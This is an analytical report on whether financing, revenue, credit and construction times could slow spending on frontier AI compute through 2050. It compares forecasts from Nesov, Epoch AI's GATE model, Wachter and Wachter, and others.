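Money could limit the largest clusters before electricity or chips do. A company can spend more on computing than it earns only while investors or lenders cover the difference. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, as much as its annualized revenue at the end of November. If that spending kept tripling every year while revenue doubled, OpenAI would spend $1.35 trillion on computing in 2029 and earn $400 billion. No company has come close to raising enough to cover such a gap, so growth in spending would have to slow towards that of revenue well before then.

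### OpenAI's own projection

OpenAI expected a similar slowdown in 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the company's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported that September. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. The paper assumes that growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate.

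One question is how a slowdown would affect the "time horizon" of AI agents, a measure from the research group METR. An agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, more compute makes AI more capable in two ways: developers can train larger models, and they can run more experiments to find better algorithms. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, then on a logarithmic scale:

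future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute ÷ past growth of compute)

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projection, agents first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

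The paper gives no growth rate for OpenAI's projection, but its dates allow a rough estimate. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, and OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate. If that trend continued, agents would reach month-long tasks one to two years after the start of 2028. The slower path takes five to six years, so compute must be growing about a quarter as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 1.4 times a year. Price-performance alone improves about that fast, so OpenAI seems to have projected almost flat research spending by 2030.

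Some evidence supports the link between compute and time horizon. Among differently sized models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks delayed by seven years instead of two. The forecasting model also makes the disputed assumption that AI cannot speed up research without more compute.

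The calculation assumes that spending will slow, so its result is not evidence of a slowdown. The only evidence is a plan that OpenAI drew up in 2025, and OpenAI has some reason to show costs levelling off because it needs outside funding.

### Nesov's estimate for 2050

Vladimir Nesov argued more explicitly for a slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong forum post from spring 2025. He estimated that a training system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, so the cost was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he called "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become much more capable by then.

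Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. Nesov calculated that the compute of training systems would increase 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The arithmetic is right, and although the growth rate comes from only two systems, it is close to the 2.5 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found for cluster costs. The assumption that spending then stays flat for two decades is much weaker. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* started from the supply of chips instead and expected compute to grow about 1.56 times a year, with production rising 1.3-fold and chips improving 1.2-fold. In response, Nesov estimated how much investment might grow, which led him to one of the few explicit figures anyone has given for 2050:

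1. The largest projects of the dot-com boom, around 2000, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars.
2. Twenty-five years later, the largest cloud companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much.
3. By analogy, the largest AI companies of 2050 might each invest three times as much per year as the largest project of 2027–2029 cost: 3 × $140 billion = $420 billion.
4. Nvidia makes a major hardware change about every two years, so one training system could absorb two years of investment: 2 × $420 billion = $840 billion.

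The cost rises sixfold in 22 years, or 8.5% a year. The second step is out of date. S&P Global Ratings expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $750 billion in 2026, according to FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. That is an average of $150 billion each, six to eight times the dot-com figure, and with it the same method gives $1.7–2.2 trillion for 2050. The fourth step makes the estimate too high, because it assumes that a company puts everything it invests over two years into one training system. If only a quarter went into that system, Nesov's original inputs would give $210 billion. The estimate could easily be four times too high or too low.

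The $840 billion is also the cost of a cluster, and a six-month training run on new hardware would use up about $134 billion of it. That is roughly two-fifths of the central figure in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model and more than 400 times the superforecasters' median. An argument for a slowdown can still imply very high spending, because spending would already be high when the slowdown began.

Nesov's forecast assumed that training models to reason would fail to scale and that nothing else would transform the industry before 2045, a future he did not particularly expect. Even under those assumptions, he expected a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

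Another commenter thought data centres could cost 30–60% less if Nvidia's profit margins disappeared. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years.

### Longer construction times

Investors may slow spending even if they could afford more, because they want to see results before paying for the next expansion. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they will have to wait longer each time. Larger sums require things that take longer to build:

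| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

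Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Longer waits would delay this to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.6 times a year.

Epoch AI's five-year delay depends on investors proceeding in steps, so that the waits accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, so a company that planned the whole expansion at once would be delayed by less than two years. Epoch AI also acknowledged that a tenfold increase might add only four months, and that developers could keep the largest training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the compute.

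The record since then is mixed. OpenAI's growth has sped up, as it planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects Hyperion to be the largest site in the world by January 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site, however, has been delayed by more than half a year. Builders can evidently work faster than usual when they have enough money and a strong reason to hurry. A new chip factory is harder to rush, and companies have not yet reached the scale at which a single cluster would require one.

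### Revenue in 2026

Revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion of annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year, also called run rate) by the end of 2026. They reached $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

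You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, give similar figures for the summer. The last row of the table comes from later reports:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| October–November 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

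Some earlier reports overstated OpenAI's annualized revenue by about $20 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), but You and Bye used a figure that was already close to the corrected one.

The two companies' revenue rose 3.5-fold in the first seven or eight months of the year but only 25% in the next three, a pace that would slightly more than double it in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as at the end of September, and its revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

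Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, then to $17 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure equals $68 billion a year, barely above the run rate reported for the end of July. Anthropic therefore hardly grew in August and September, and most of the rise in its run rate to $81 billion came in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the weak quarter mainly on stronger competing models and expects growth to pick up. Anthropic is more cautious. Its filing warns investors that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

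You and Bye offer two explanations for the boom. Coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, much as ChatGPT did three years earlier. OpenAI's revenue then grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024, and the present surge could fade in the same way. Alternatively, each advance in capability may open a new market, in which case growth would continue as long as the models improve. The figures since August fit the first explanation slightly better, but one quarter is too short to settle the question. Even under the second, growth would eventually have to slow, because if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years.

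### Whether revenue covers the computing

Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute costs during 2026. The company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It also generated about $3.5 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. These figures were strong evidence against the claim that spending had exceeded what customers would pay. But in the third quarter Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, so its revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70.

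Contracts will raise compute spending further. Anthropic's compute commitments have risen slightly to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. To earn $2.08 in revenue for each dollar due, Anthropic would need $147 billion over those 12 months, 1.8 times its October run rate.

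Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of $117 billion a year after September 2027. Existing contracts thus imply much slower growth than the fourfold annual rise in Anthropic's recent compute bills. The contracts set only a minimum, because the company can sign more.

Anthropic can also cover a shortfall for some time. Tully reports that it has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and is expected to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. OpenAI depends more on outside money. Its operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

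### The revenue needed for a $200 billion cluster

By the depreciation formula given earlier, a new $200 billion cluster would lose about $64 billion of its value in a year. Running it would cost about $6 billion more, so a company that could spread the purchase price over the hardware's life would need $70 billion a year. If it spent half its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the second quarter, and used half of that computing budget for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would need annual revenue of $280 billion. That is 3.5 times Anthropic's current revenue and 5.6 times OpenAI's.

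Without financing, the company would have to buy the hardware outright, perhaps over two years at $100 billion a year. At the same shares, it would need $400 billion in revenue, five times Anthropic's current figure and eight times OpenAI's.

Revenue would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year to reach these levels by the start of 2030. Both companies' revenue grew faster than that over 2026 as a whole, so a cluster of this size looks affordable even if growth slows considerably. Investors are already counting on such revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion was justified only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030, and Tully expects the company to go public at about twice that valuation.

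Nesov's $770 billion system would require more than $1 trillion of annual revenue, or 13 times what Anthropic earns now, even with the price spread over the hardware's life. He was probably right that only a transformative commercial success could pay for it, but the point at which he expected spending to depend on such a success looks a little early. If revenue doubles each year, spending on the largest clusters could keep growing at its recent pace until about 2029, and then it would have to slow.

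### Cash flow and credit

AI developers rent much of their hardware from cloud companies, which have to pay for it first. According to Epoch AI, the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing 23% a year, while their capital expenditure has been growing 70% a year. By the second quarter of 2026, the five together were investing more than their operations brought in (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). If they could not borrow or raise money from shareholders, the growth of their investment would have to slow to 23% a year.

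They have borrowed instead. FI Desk reports that large American cloud companies issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) expects all six companies it covers, these five and SpaceX, to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029. The agency's models generally assume that revenue will grow faster and investment will grow more slowly from 2028.

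The agency expects the six companies to invest more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). If they follow the agency's forecasts, they will have spent about $2.5 trillion of that by the end of 2027. The remaining $4.5 trillion would average $1.5 trillion a year from 2028 through 2030, so growth in their investment would slow to less than 10% a year.

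But S&P Global Ratings has underestimated investment before. FI Desk describes an S&P report which forecast that the five largest companies would spend $1 trillion in 2029 and start to recover in 2027 or 2028. By August, S&P expected the group of six to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. According to PPC Land, S&P admitted in July that it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest, and raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for the year to May 2027 from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion.

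The weakest company is most likely to run short of credit first. Another downgrade would take about $117 billion of Oracle's bonds out of investment grade, according to 鲍's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, a Chinese news report on S&P's warnings. The report notes that none of the six companies discloses its return on AI investment, so S&P has to assume that the spending will pay off. The report also warns that the companies guarantee and finance one another's projects, so a fall in demand could hurt many of them at once.

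Other analysts are less worried. Moody's, a competing agency, published *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026) on the same day as S&P's August report. The five largest companies remain very profitable. So far, lenders have limited Oracle's ability to borrow more than they have limited the industry's spending.

### Deliberate limits

Developers or governments could also slow spending on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

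A discussion draft in the US Congress, called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Neither proposal is in force.

Both would limit what AI can do, which affects spending only indirectly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate, with a wide margin of error, that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 each year. If a limit held capability constant, the compute needed to reach that capability would shrink every year and chips would get cheaper, so the cost of the largest run could fall about fivefold a year. None of the revenue or credit shortages in these forecasts would have as strong an effect on spending.

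A limit on perplexity might work less well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that developers could easily game the measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such training uses chips less efficiently, so developers could comply with the limit and still spend more on each run.

Companies also have little reason to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to slow its development only if the whole industry does, and notes that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Its contracts also reduce its incentive to slow down. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion of computing deals listed in the prospectus, so it would have to pay for most of that capacity even if an agreement kept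 it from training larger models.

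## Economic models that derive investment from its expected return

Most of the forecasts so far assume a path for spending, by extending a trend or fixing a ceiling such as 0.14% of world output. Economic models can instead calculate the path from the expected return on the spending. In such a model, investors keep building data centres until the cost of another one equals the income they expect from it. Spending then has no fixed ceiling, but the modeller has to assume what AI will be able to do and how valuable that will be.

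Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) starts with assumptions about AI's future abilities and calculates how much investment they justify. The economists Jessica and Jonathan Wachter instead start with the investment companies have planned and calculate what AI would have to achieve to justify it. Both models cover total investment in AI, not the cost of one training run.

### How GATE works

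*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) centers on a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks that people do now, automation raises world output, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The money goes into chips and data centres, or into research that makes hardware and software more efficient. Buying chips quickly costs extra, because manufacturers need new factories and scarce equipment:

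I = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

- I is total spending on new computing hardware in a year.
- Q is the existing stock of computing power, in FLOP per year.
- H is the computing power that a dollar buys when nobody is in a hurry.
- x is the computing power added in the year, as a fraction of the existing stock.
- a and χ determine how steeply the cost rises. Their default values are 2 years and 4.

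Under the default values, adding half as much computing power as already exists costs 3.75 times the normal price, adding as much as already exists costs 10 times, and adding twice as much costs 39 times. Each year 30% of the existing stock fails, so Q grows by x − 0.3. Ordinary capital, such as factories, is much easier to expand. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs only 5% extra.

Research has strongly diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%.

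GATE uses effective compute, as the Direct Approach model does, so better algorithms count as extra FLOP. In GATE, AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start and all of them once a training run reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure that comes from Cotra's forecast. Automation starts to rise at about 10^30.5 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds about 15% of all tasks. A trained model can also handle harder tasks by running for longer, which GATE treats as making the training run up to 316 times larger. Automation would therefore start to rise with a run of about 10^28 FLOP, some 20 times the size of Grok 4's before counting better algorithms.

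Once AI can do a task, the number of AI workers on it equals the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to match one person. The hardest tasks need 10²⁴ FLOP a year per worker. At the starting price of hardware, the chips needed to replace one person on these tasks would cost $1 million.

World output then depends on labour and ordinary capital:

output = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

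effective labour = [average over all tasks of (labour on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is a constant, and ρ sets how well plentiful labour on one task can make up for scarce labour on another. The default of −0.65 makes tasks complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the others contribute.

A single imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and hardware and software research. The planner also divides compute between training and running models. The aim is to maximise the welfare of a typical household over time:

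welfare = sum over years t of e^(−(β − n) × t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, and η determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default η, a person whose consumption has doubled values another dollar 37% as much as before. The model has no exact solution, so a computer program guesses all the planner's decisions over 160 years, then repeatedly adjusts them until welfare stops rising.

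| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion |
| Computing power per dollar of hardware, H | 10¹⁸ FLOP a year | 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
| Steepness of the cost of rushing, χ | 4 | 3–5 |
| Compute needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10³³–10⁴¹ |
| Tasks that AI can do at the start | 10% | 5–20% |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
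| Discount rate, β | 5% a year | 3–7% |
| Aversion to unequal consumption, η | 1.45 | 1–6 |

### The $25 trillion result

With these defaults, the planner in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is more than 50 times what the nine largest cloud companies invested that year.

The planner rushes even though doing so steeply raises the cost of computing power. By the formula above, with the default starting stock of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, spending $25 trillion on chips would add only about four times as much computing power as spending $200 billion. The planner accepts this because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI will eventually do all of that work, reaching that point even a few years sooner is worth tens of trillions of dollars.

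The planner also has advantages that no company has. By default, the model's investors are certain that AI will eventually automate every task, according to Epoch AI's documentation. They receive the full benefit of their research, while a real developer's discoveries soon help its competitors. And because the planner acts for the whole world, it does not have to raise money from lenders who doubt the plan.

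Potlogea and Ho tested two of these explanations. Reducing the return that the planner sees on research, to represent benefits that go to others, barely changed investment in 2025. When they then also had investors face a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still more than $16 trillion.

The test of spillovers reduces only the return on research. Companies may also fail to capture most of the value of running AI on their chips, if competition forces them to lower their prices. Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation or heavy taxes, doubts about automating physical work, and people's tendency to expect things to stay normal. They do not know which matters most, and they accept that investors may see a flaw in the model that they themselves have missed. They still treat the result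 as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

Erdil and colleagues give no dollar figures for later decades. Their investment charts are illustrations, and users generate their own paths by changing the inputs. Nearly all the growth in AI's share of the economy happens in one jump at the start, and the high starting share limits how fast investment can grow after the first year. If investment already takes 24% of output, even a rise to 100% by 2050 would make it grow only about six percentage points a year faster than output.

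After that, investment can grow quickly only if world output does. In the default run, output grows more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and more than 30% a year when it can do 50–70%. After full automation, growth settles at a steady rate. GATE therefore implies that AI investment grows roughly 20–30% a year or more while automation is under way, but it doesn't imply a specific average to 2050. It also measures the largest training run only in FLOP and treats training as one run that never ends, so it gives no cost for a particular model.

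### Objections to GATE and the replies

In the default run, world output grows 23% in 2027, about nine times the rate the IMF projects. On the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of this at about one in a thousand. Such growth would require large gains in almost all work, including mining ore by hand and cleaning houses. Housing and medical trials would also be hard to speed up so quickly.

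Potlogea and Ho agree that the figure is extremely unlikely. They say that GATE is meant for qualitative lessons, and Epoch AI says that the model's results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts. The 2027 figure also depended on investment of $25 trillion in 2025, which did not happen. Slow growth in 2027 will therefore be evidence against the assumption that the world invests like the planner, but will provide little evidence about what such investment would have achieved.

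Benzell and Fradkin object more fundamentally to how the model combines tasks. A single number, ρ, sets how strongly any two tasks complement each other, so in the model, trimming a hedge complements driving a bus exactly as much as washing hair complements cutting it. Automating a task may also add little value. Fradkin gives the example of the podcast's transcript, which software now produces almost unaided. Without the software, the podcast would probably have no transcript.

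The value of ρ makes a large difference. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks. The formula for effective labour then gives these increases compared with no automation:

| Setting | People can move to the other tasks | People cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.65 (default) | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| ρ = −5 (strictest in the range) | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |

In reply, Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter values of ρ usually still produce a large acceleration within five years. They also tested the weaker return on research and the uncertain investors together, while preventing workers from changing tasks. In that test, world output still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

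This result depends more on the assumptions than it seems to. Investors in these runs doubt that full automation is possible, but it always is, so the tasks that hold back growth are eventually automated. According to Epoch AI's documentation, users can set a lower limit on automation, such as 80% of tasks, which would be a more demanding test.

Benzell and Fradkin also think the curve that turns compute into automation is made up. Erdil and colleagues concede that they have "only weak evidence" for how gradually automation proceeds, and their estimates of the compute needed to automate everything differ by a factor of 100 million. The $25 trillion investment figure depends on these inputs, so it is no more reliable than they are.

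GATE also omits factors that would lower the result. It has no limit on training data and no explicit limit on electricity, and it does not model how long businesses take to adopt new technology. Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious, because in the model AI cannot speed up research outside computing and software cannot improve itself without more investment. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more and more constraints would eventually guarantee the result that critics expect.

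### Working backwards from planned spending

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer what managers at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle believe about AI from the companies' capital expenditure. If the managers are not knowingly wasting money, they must expect AI to be productive enough for the last dollar invested to at least break even. This method does not require an assumption about how compute turns into ability.

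The model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. In each, output is (productivity)^⅔ × (capital)^⅓. A company adds capital until another dollar of it brings in just enough to cover its cost. In the AI sector, that cost is 40 cents a year, of which 25 cents replace worn-out equipment and 15 cents are the return investors require. If productivity is multiplied by m, the company has to multiply its capital by m as well before another dollar again brings in only 40 cents a year. The size of the rise in productivity can therefore be inferred from the surge in investment.

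The calculation has three steps:

1. **Capital before the boom.** The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out each year, the capital was worth $620 billion.
2. **Investment in the boom.** Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. Of this, $755 billion is the forecast for 2026, and $1,090 billion is the paper's own estimate for 2027, based on leases and contracts in company filings.
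3. **The rise in productivity.** The investment has to replace the original capital's wear for one year, expand the capital m-fold, and replace the wear on the larger amount for three years. Total investment is thus $620 billion × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m), which gives m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.7.

The required return cancels out of this calculation, but the result still depends on the rate of wear and the starting amount. If the cost of buildings is spread over 20 years and that of equipment over five, wear averages 15% a year instead of 25%, and m falls to 2.2. Some of the initial $155 billion was for purposes other than AI. If only half of it was for AI and the other half stayed constant, m would be about 4.4. The calculation is therefore better evidence for a several-fold gain than for the specific figure of 2.7.

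The AI sector was about 3% of the economy before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity adds only 5% to US output by 2030.

### Further booms in 2029 and 2030

Wachter and Wachter then allow for more jumps of the same size. They give a further boom a 50% chance in each of 2028 and 2029, with the rise in productivity arriving a year later. They chose the 50% figure, rather than estimating it, because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite the wide spread of forecasts for human-level AI as support.

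| Scenario | Chance | Further booms | Total rise in AI-sector productivity | Addition to US output by 2030 | Yearly AI investment after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | 0 | 2.7 times | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 50% | 1 | 7.2 times | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 25% | 2 | 19.5 times | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The last column is the spending needed to replace worn-out equipment if no more booms follow. In the moderate scenario, this is 60% below the estimate for 2027, even though AI has been as productive as the companies expected. Much of today's spending expands the capital to its new level, which the companies will then only have to maintain. A sharp fall in investment around 2030 would therefore not by itself prove that the boom was a mistake.

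The possibility of a boom also raises spending. When there is a 50% chance of a boom in the following year, companies want 78% more capital, because a shortage of computing power would cost them a lot if productivity jumped. In the simplest version of the model, they invest $1.7 trillion in 2028 in every scenario, then $5.8 trillion in 2029 if the boom has arrived or $0.7 trillion if it has not. To smooth these swings, Wachter and Wachter assume that companies close a third of the gap between their current and desired capital each year. They chose this rule by hand because standard formulas for adjustment costs make investment jump and then slow down, while actual investment has been accelerating.

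None of these paths includes a limit on the supply of electricity. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the capital in the transformative scenario would need about 125 gigawatts and the capital in the singularity scenario about 340, whereas Epoch AI forecasts about 100 for 2030. At the $12.5 billion a gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter assume, the same capital would need about three times as much power.

### Investment growth to 2050

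After 2030, the chance of a boom drops to about 4% a year, a figure Wachter and Wachter derive from the stock market. Shares in the S&P 500 pay a dividend of about 1% of their price, while investors require a return of about 8%, so they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. A 4% annual chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces average growth of 6.8% a year, close to that 7%. This derivation is the weakest step in the paper, because it uses the expected growth of the whole stock market to measure that of the AI sector. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, so a low dividend yield overstates the growth investors expect from the economy.

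The paper simulates output to 2050 but gives no figure for investment in that year. One follows from its assumption that capital grows at the same average rate as the AI sector. Over 20 years, 6.8% a year multiplies investment by 3.7:

| Scenario | Average yearly investment in 2050 | Growth per year from $381 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| Transformative | $4.4 trillion | 10% |
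| Singularity | $11.9 trillion | 15% |

A few outcomes with several booms raise these averages. There is a 44% chance of no boom between 2030 and 2050, in which case investment stays at its level after 2030. If the largest training run took a constant share of the five companies' investment, its cost would also grow 6–15% a year.

### If companies are overinvesting

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method infers the productivity gain that managers expect, which may not happen. In the late 1990s, for example, telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. If AI turns out to be a similar bubble, the true m is smaller, the investments lose money, and companies cut back or default. If only half of the $2,452 billion was justified, m would be 1.6 by the paper's formula, instead of 2.7.

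Competition could cause overinvestment even if everyone judges the technology correctly. When companies expect the winner to take most of the market, each may build enough capacity to win, and together they may build too much. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. Even a company that expected to win would need a large gain to justify its spending, but the test cannot show that the gain is real. If some companies fail, less capital remains in use and the economy grows less than in the scenarios.

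Managers could also be too cautious, or could hold back capacity to keep prices high, and then the true gain would be larger than 2.7-fold. GATE's results suggest a larger gain, since its planner would have invested more than 60 times what these five companies spent in 2025. Both models assume that someone invests the right amount. If GATE's assumptions about automation are correct, investors are far too cautious and their spending is a poor guide to what AI can do. If the investors are right, GATE greatly overstates the return on AI. The boom that Wachter and Wachter infer from investment does not appear in productivity statistics, so those statistics cannot yet show which is right.

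## Why the projected growth rates differ

The forecasts imply that spending will grow by an average of 6% to 56% a year until 2050. Much of this range arises because forecasters measured different kinds of spending, started from different sums and averaged over different periods. The rest comes mainly from disagreement about how much of the world's output anyone would spend on one training run, and whether AI will make that output grow faster.

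### The forecasts side by side

A dagger (†) marks numbers calculated from the forecasters' figures. All other numbers are the forecasters' own, except the experts' growth range, which Hadshar inferred from the experts' answers.

| Forecast | Made in | Quantity | Starting value | Early growth per year | Ceiling or later growth | Spending in 2050 | Average growth to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
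| Cotra | 2020 | Final run | $1 billion, 2025 | Doubles every 2–2.5 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | $549 billion† | 29%† |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Largest experiment | $35 million, 2024 | 19%† to 2030 | Under 6%† | $300 million† | 8.6%† |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Largest experiment | $60 million, 2024 | No separate figure | No separate figure | $0.25–6 billion† | 5.7–19.5% |
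| Direct Approach | 2023 | Final run | $60 million, 2023 | 34–91%, later 146–246% | 0.0137–1.46% of world output | $328 billion† | 37%† |
| Epoch AI, conservative | 2025 | Cluster | $3 billion†, 2025 | 60%† to 2030 | None | $30 billion | 10%† |
| Epoch AI, median | 2025 | Cluster | $3 billion†, 2025 | 130%† to 2030 | 20% | $7.7 trillion† | 37%† |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | 2025 | Cluster | $3 billion†, 2025 | 220%† to 2030 | 30% | $190 trillion† | 56%† |
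| *Slowdown After 2028* | 2025 | Cluster | $4–5 billion, 2024 | 135% to 2028 | None, or 8.5%† in Nesov's reply to a comment | $140 billion, or $840 billion | 14%†, or 22%† |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2026 | Five companies' capital expenditure | $381 billion, 2025 | 98%† in 2026 | 6.8% after 2030 | $1.6–11.9 trillion† | 6–15%† |

GATE is missing because it gives no definite path to 2050, and the AI 2027 compute forecast because it stops in 2027.

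Projections with similar growth rates can end at very different sums. The superforecasters' median path ends at $300 million, while the conservative cluster scenario, which has a similar growth rate, ends at $30 billion. The Direct Approach and the median cluster scenario also have similar growth rates, but they end at $328 billion and $7.7 trillion.

Part of each gap arises because one forecast is for the cost of a training run and the other is for the cost of a cluster. A six-month run would cost about $5 billion on the $30 billion cluster and about $1.2 trillion on the $7.7 trillion one. After this conversion, the first pair of forecasts still differs by a factor of 16 and the second by a factor of almost four.

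### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in a common baseline to show how much it contributes to the disagreement. In the baseline, the largest run costs $490 million in 2025, as Grok 4's did, and the cost at first grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured. The cost then levels off at 0.14% of world output, with the formula and the output growth taken from Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The results are calculations from these assumptions, not anyone's forecasts.

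| Input changed | New value | Spending in 2030 | Spending in 2050 | Average growth, 2025–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | $35 billion | $328 billion | 30% |
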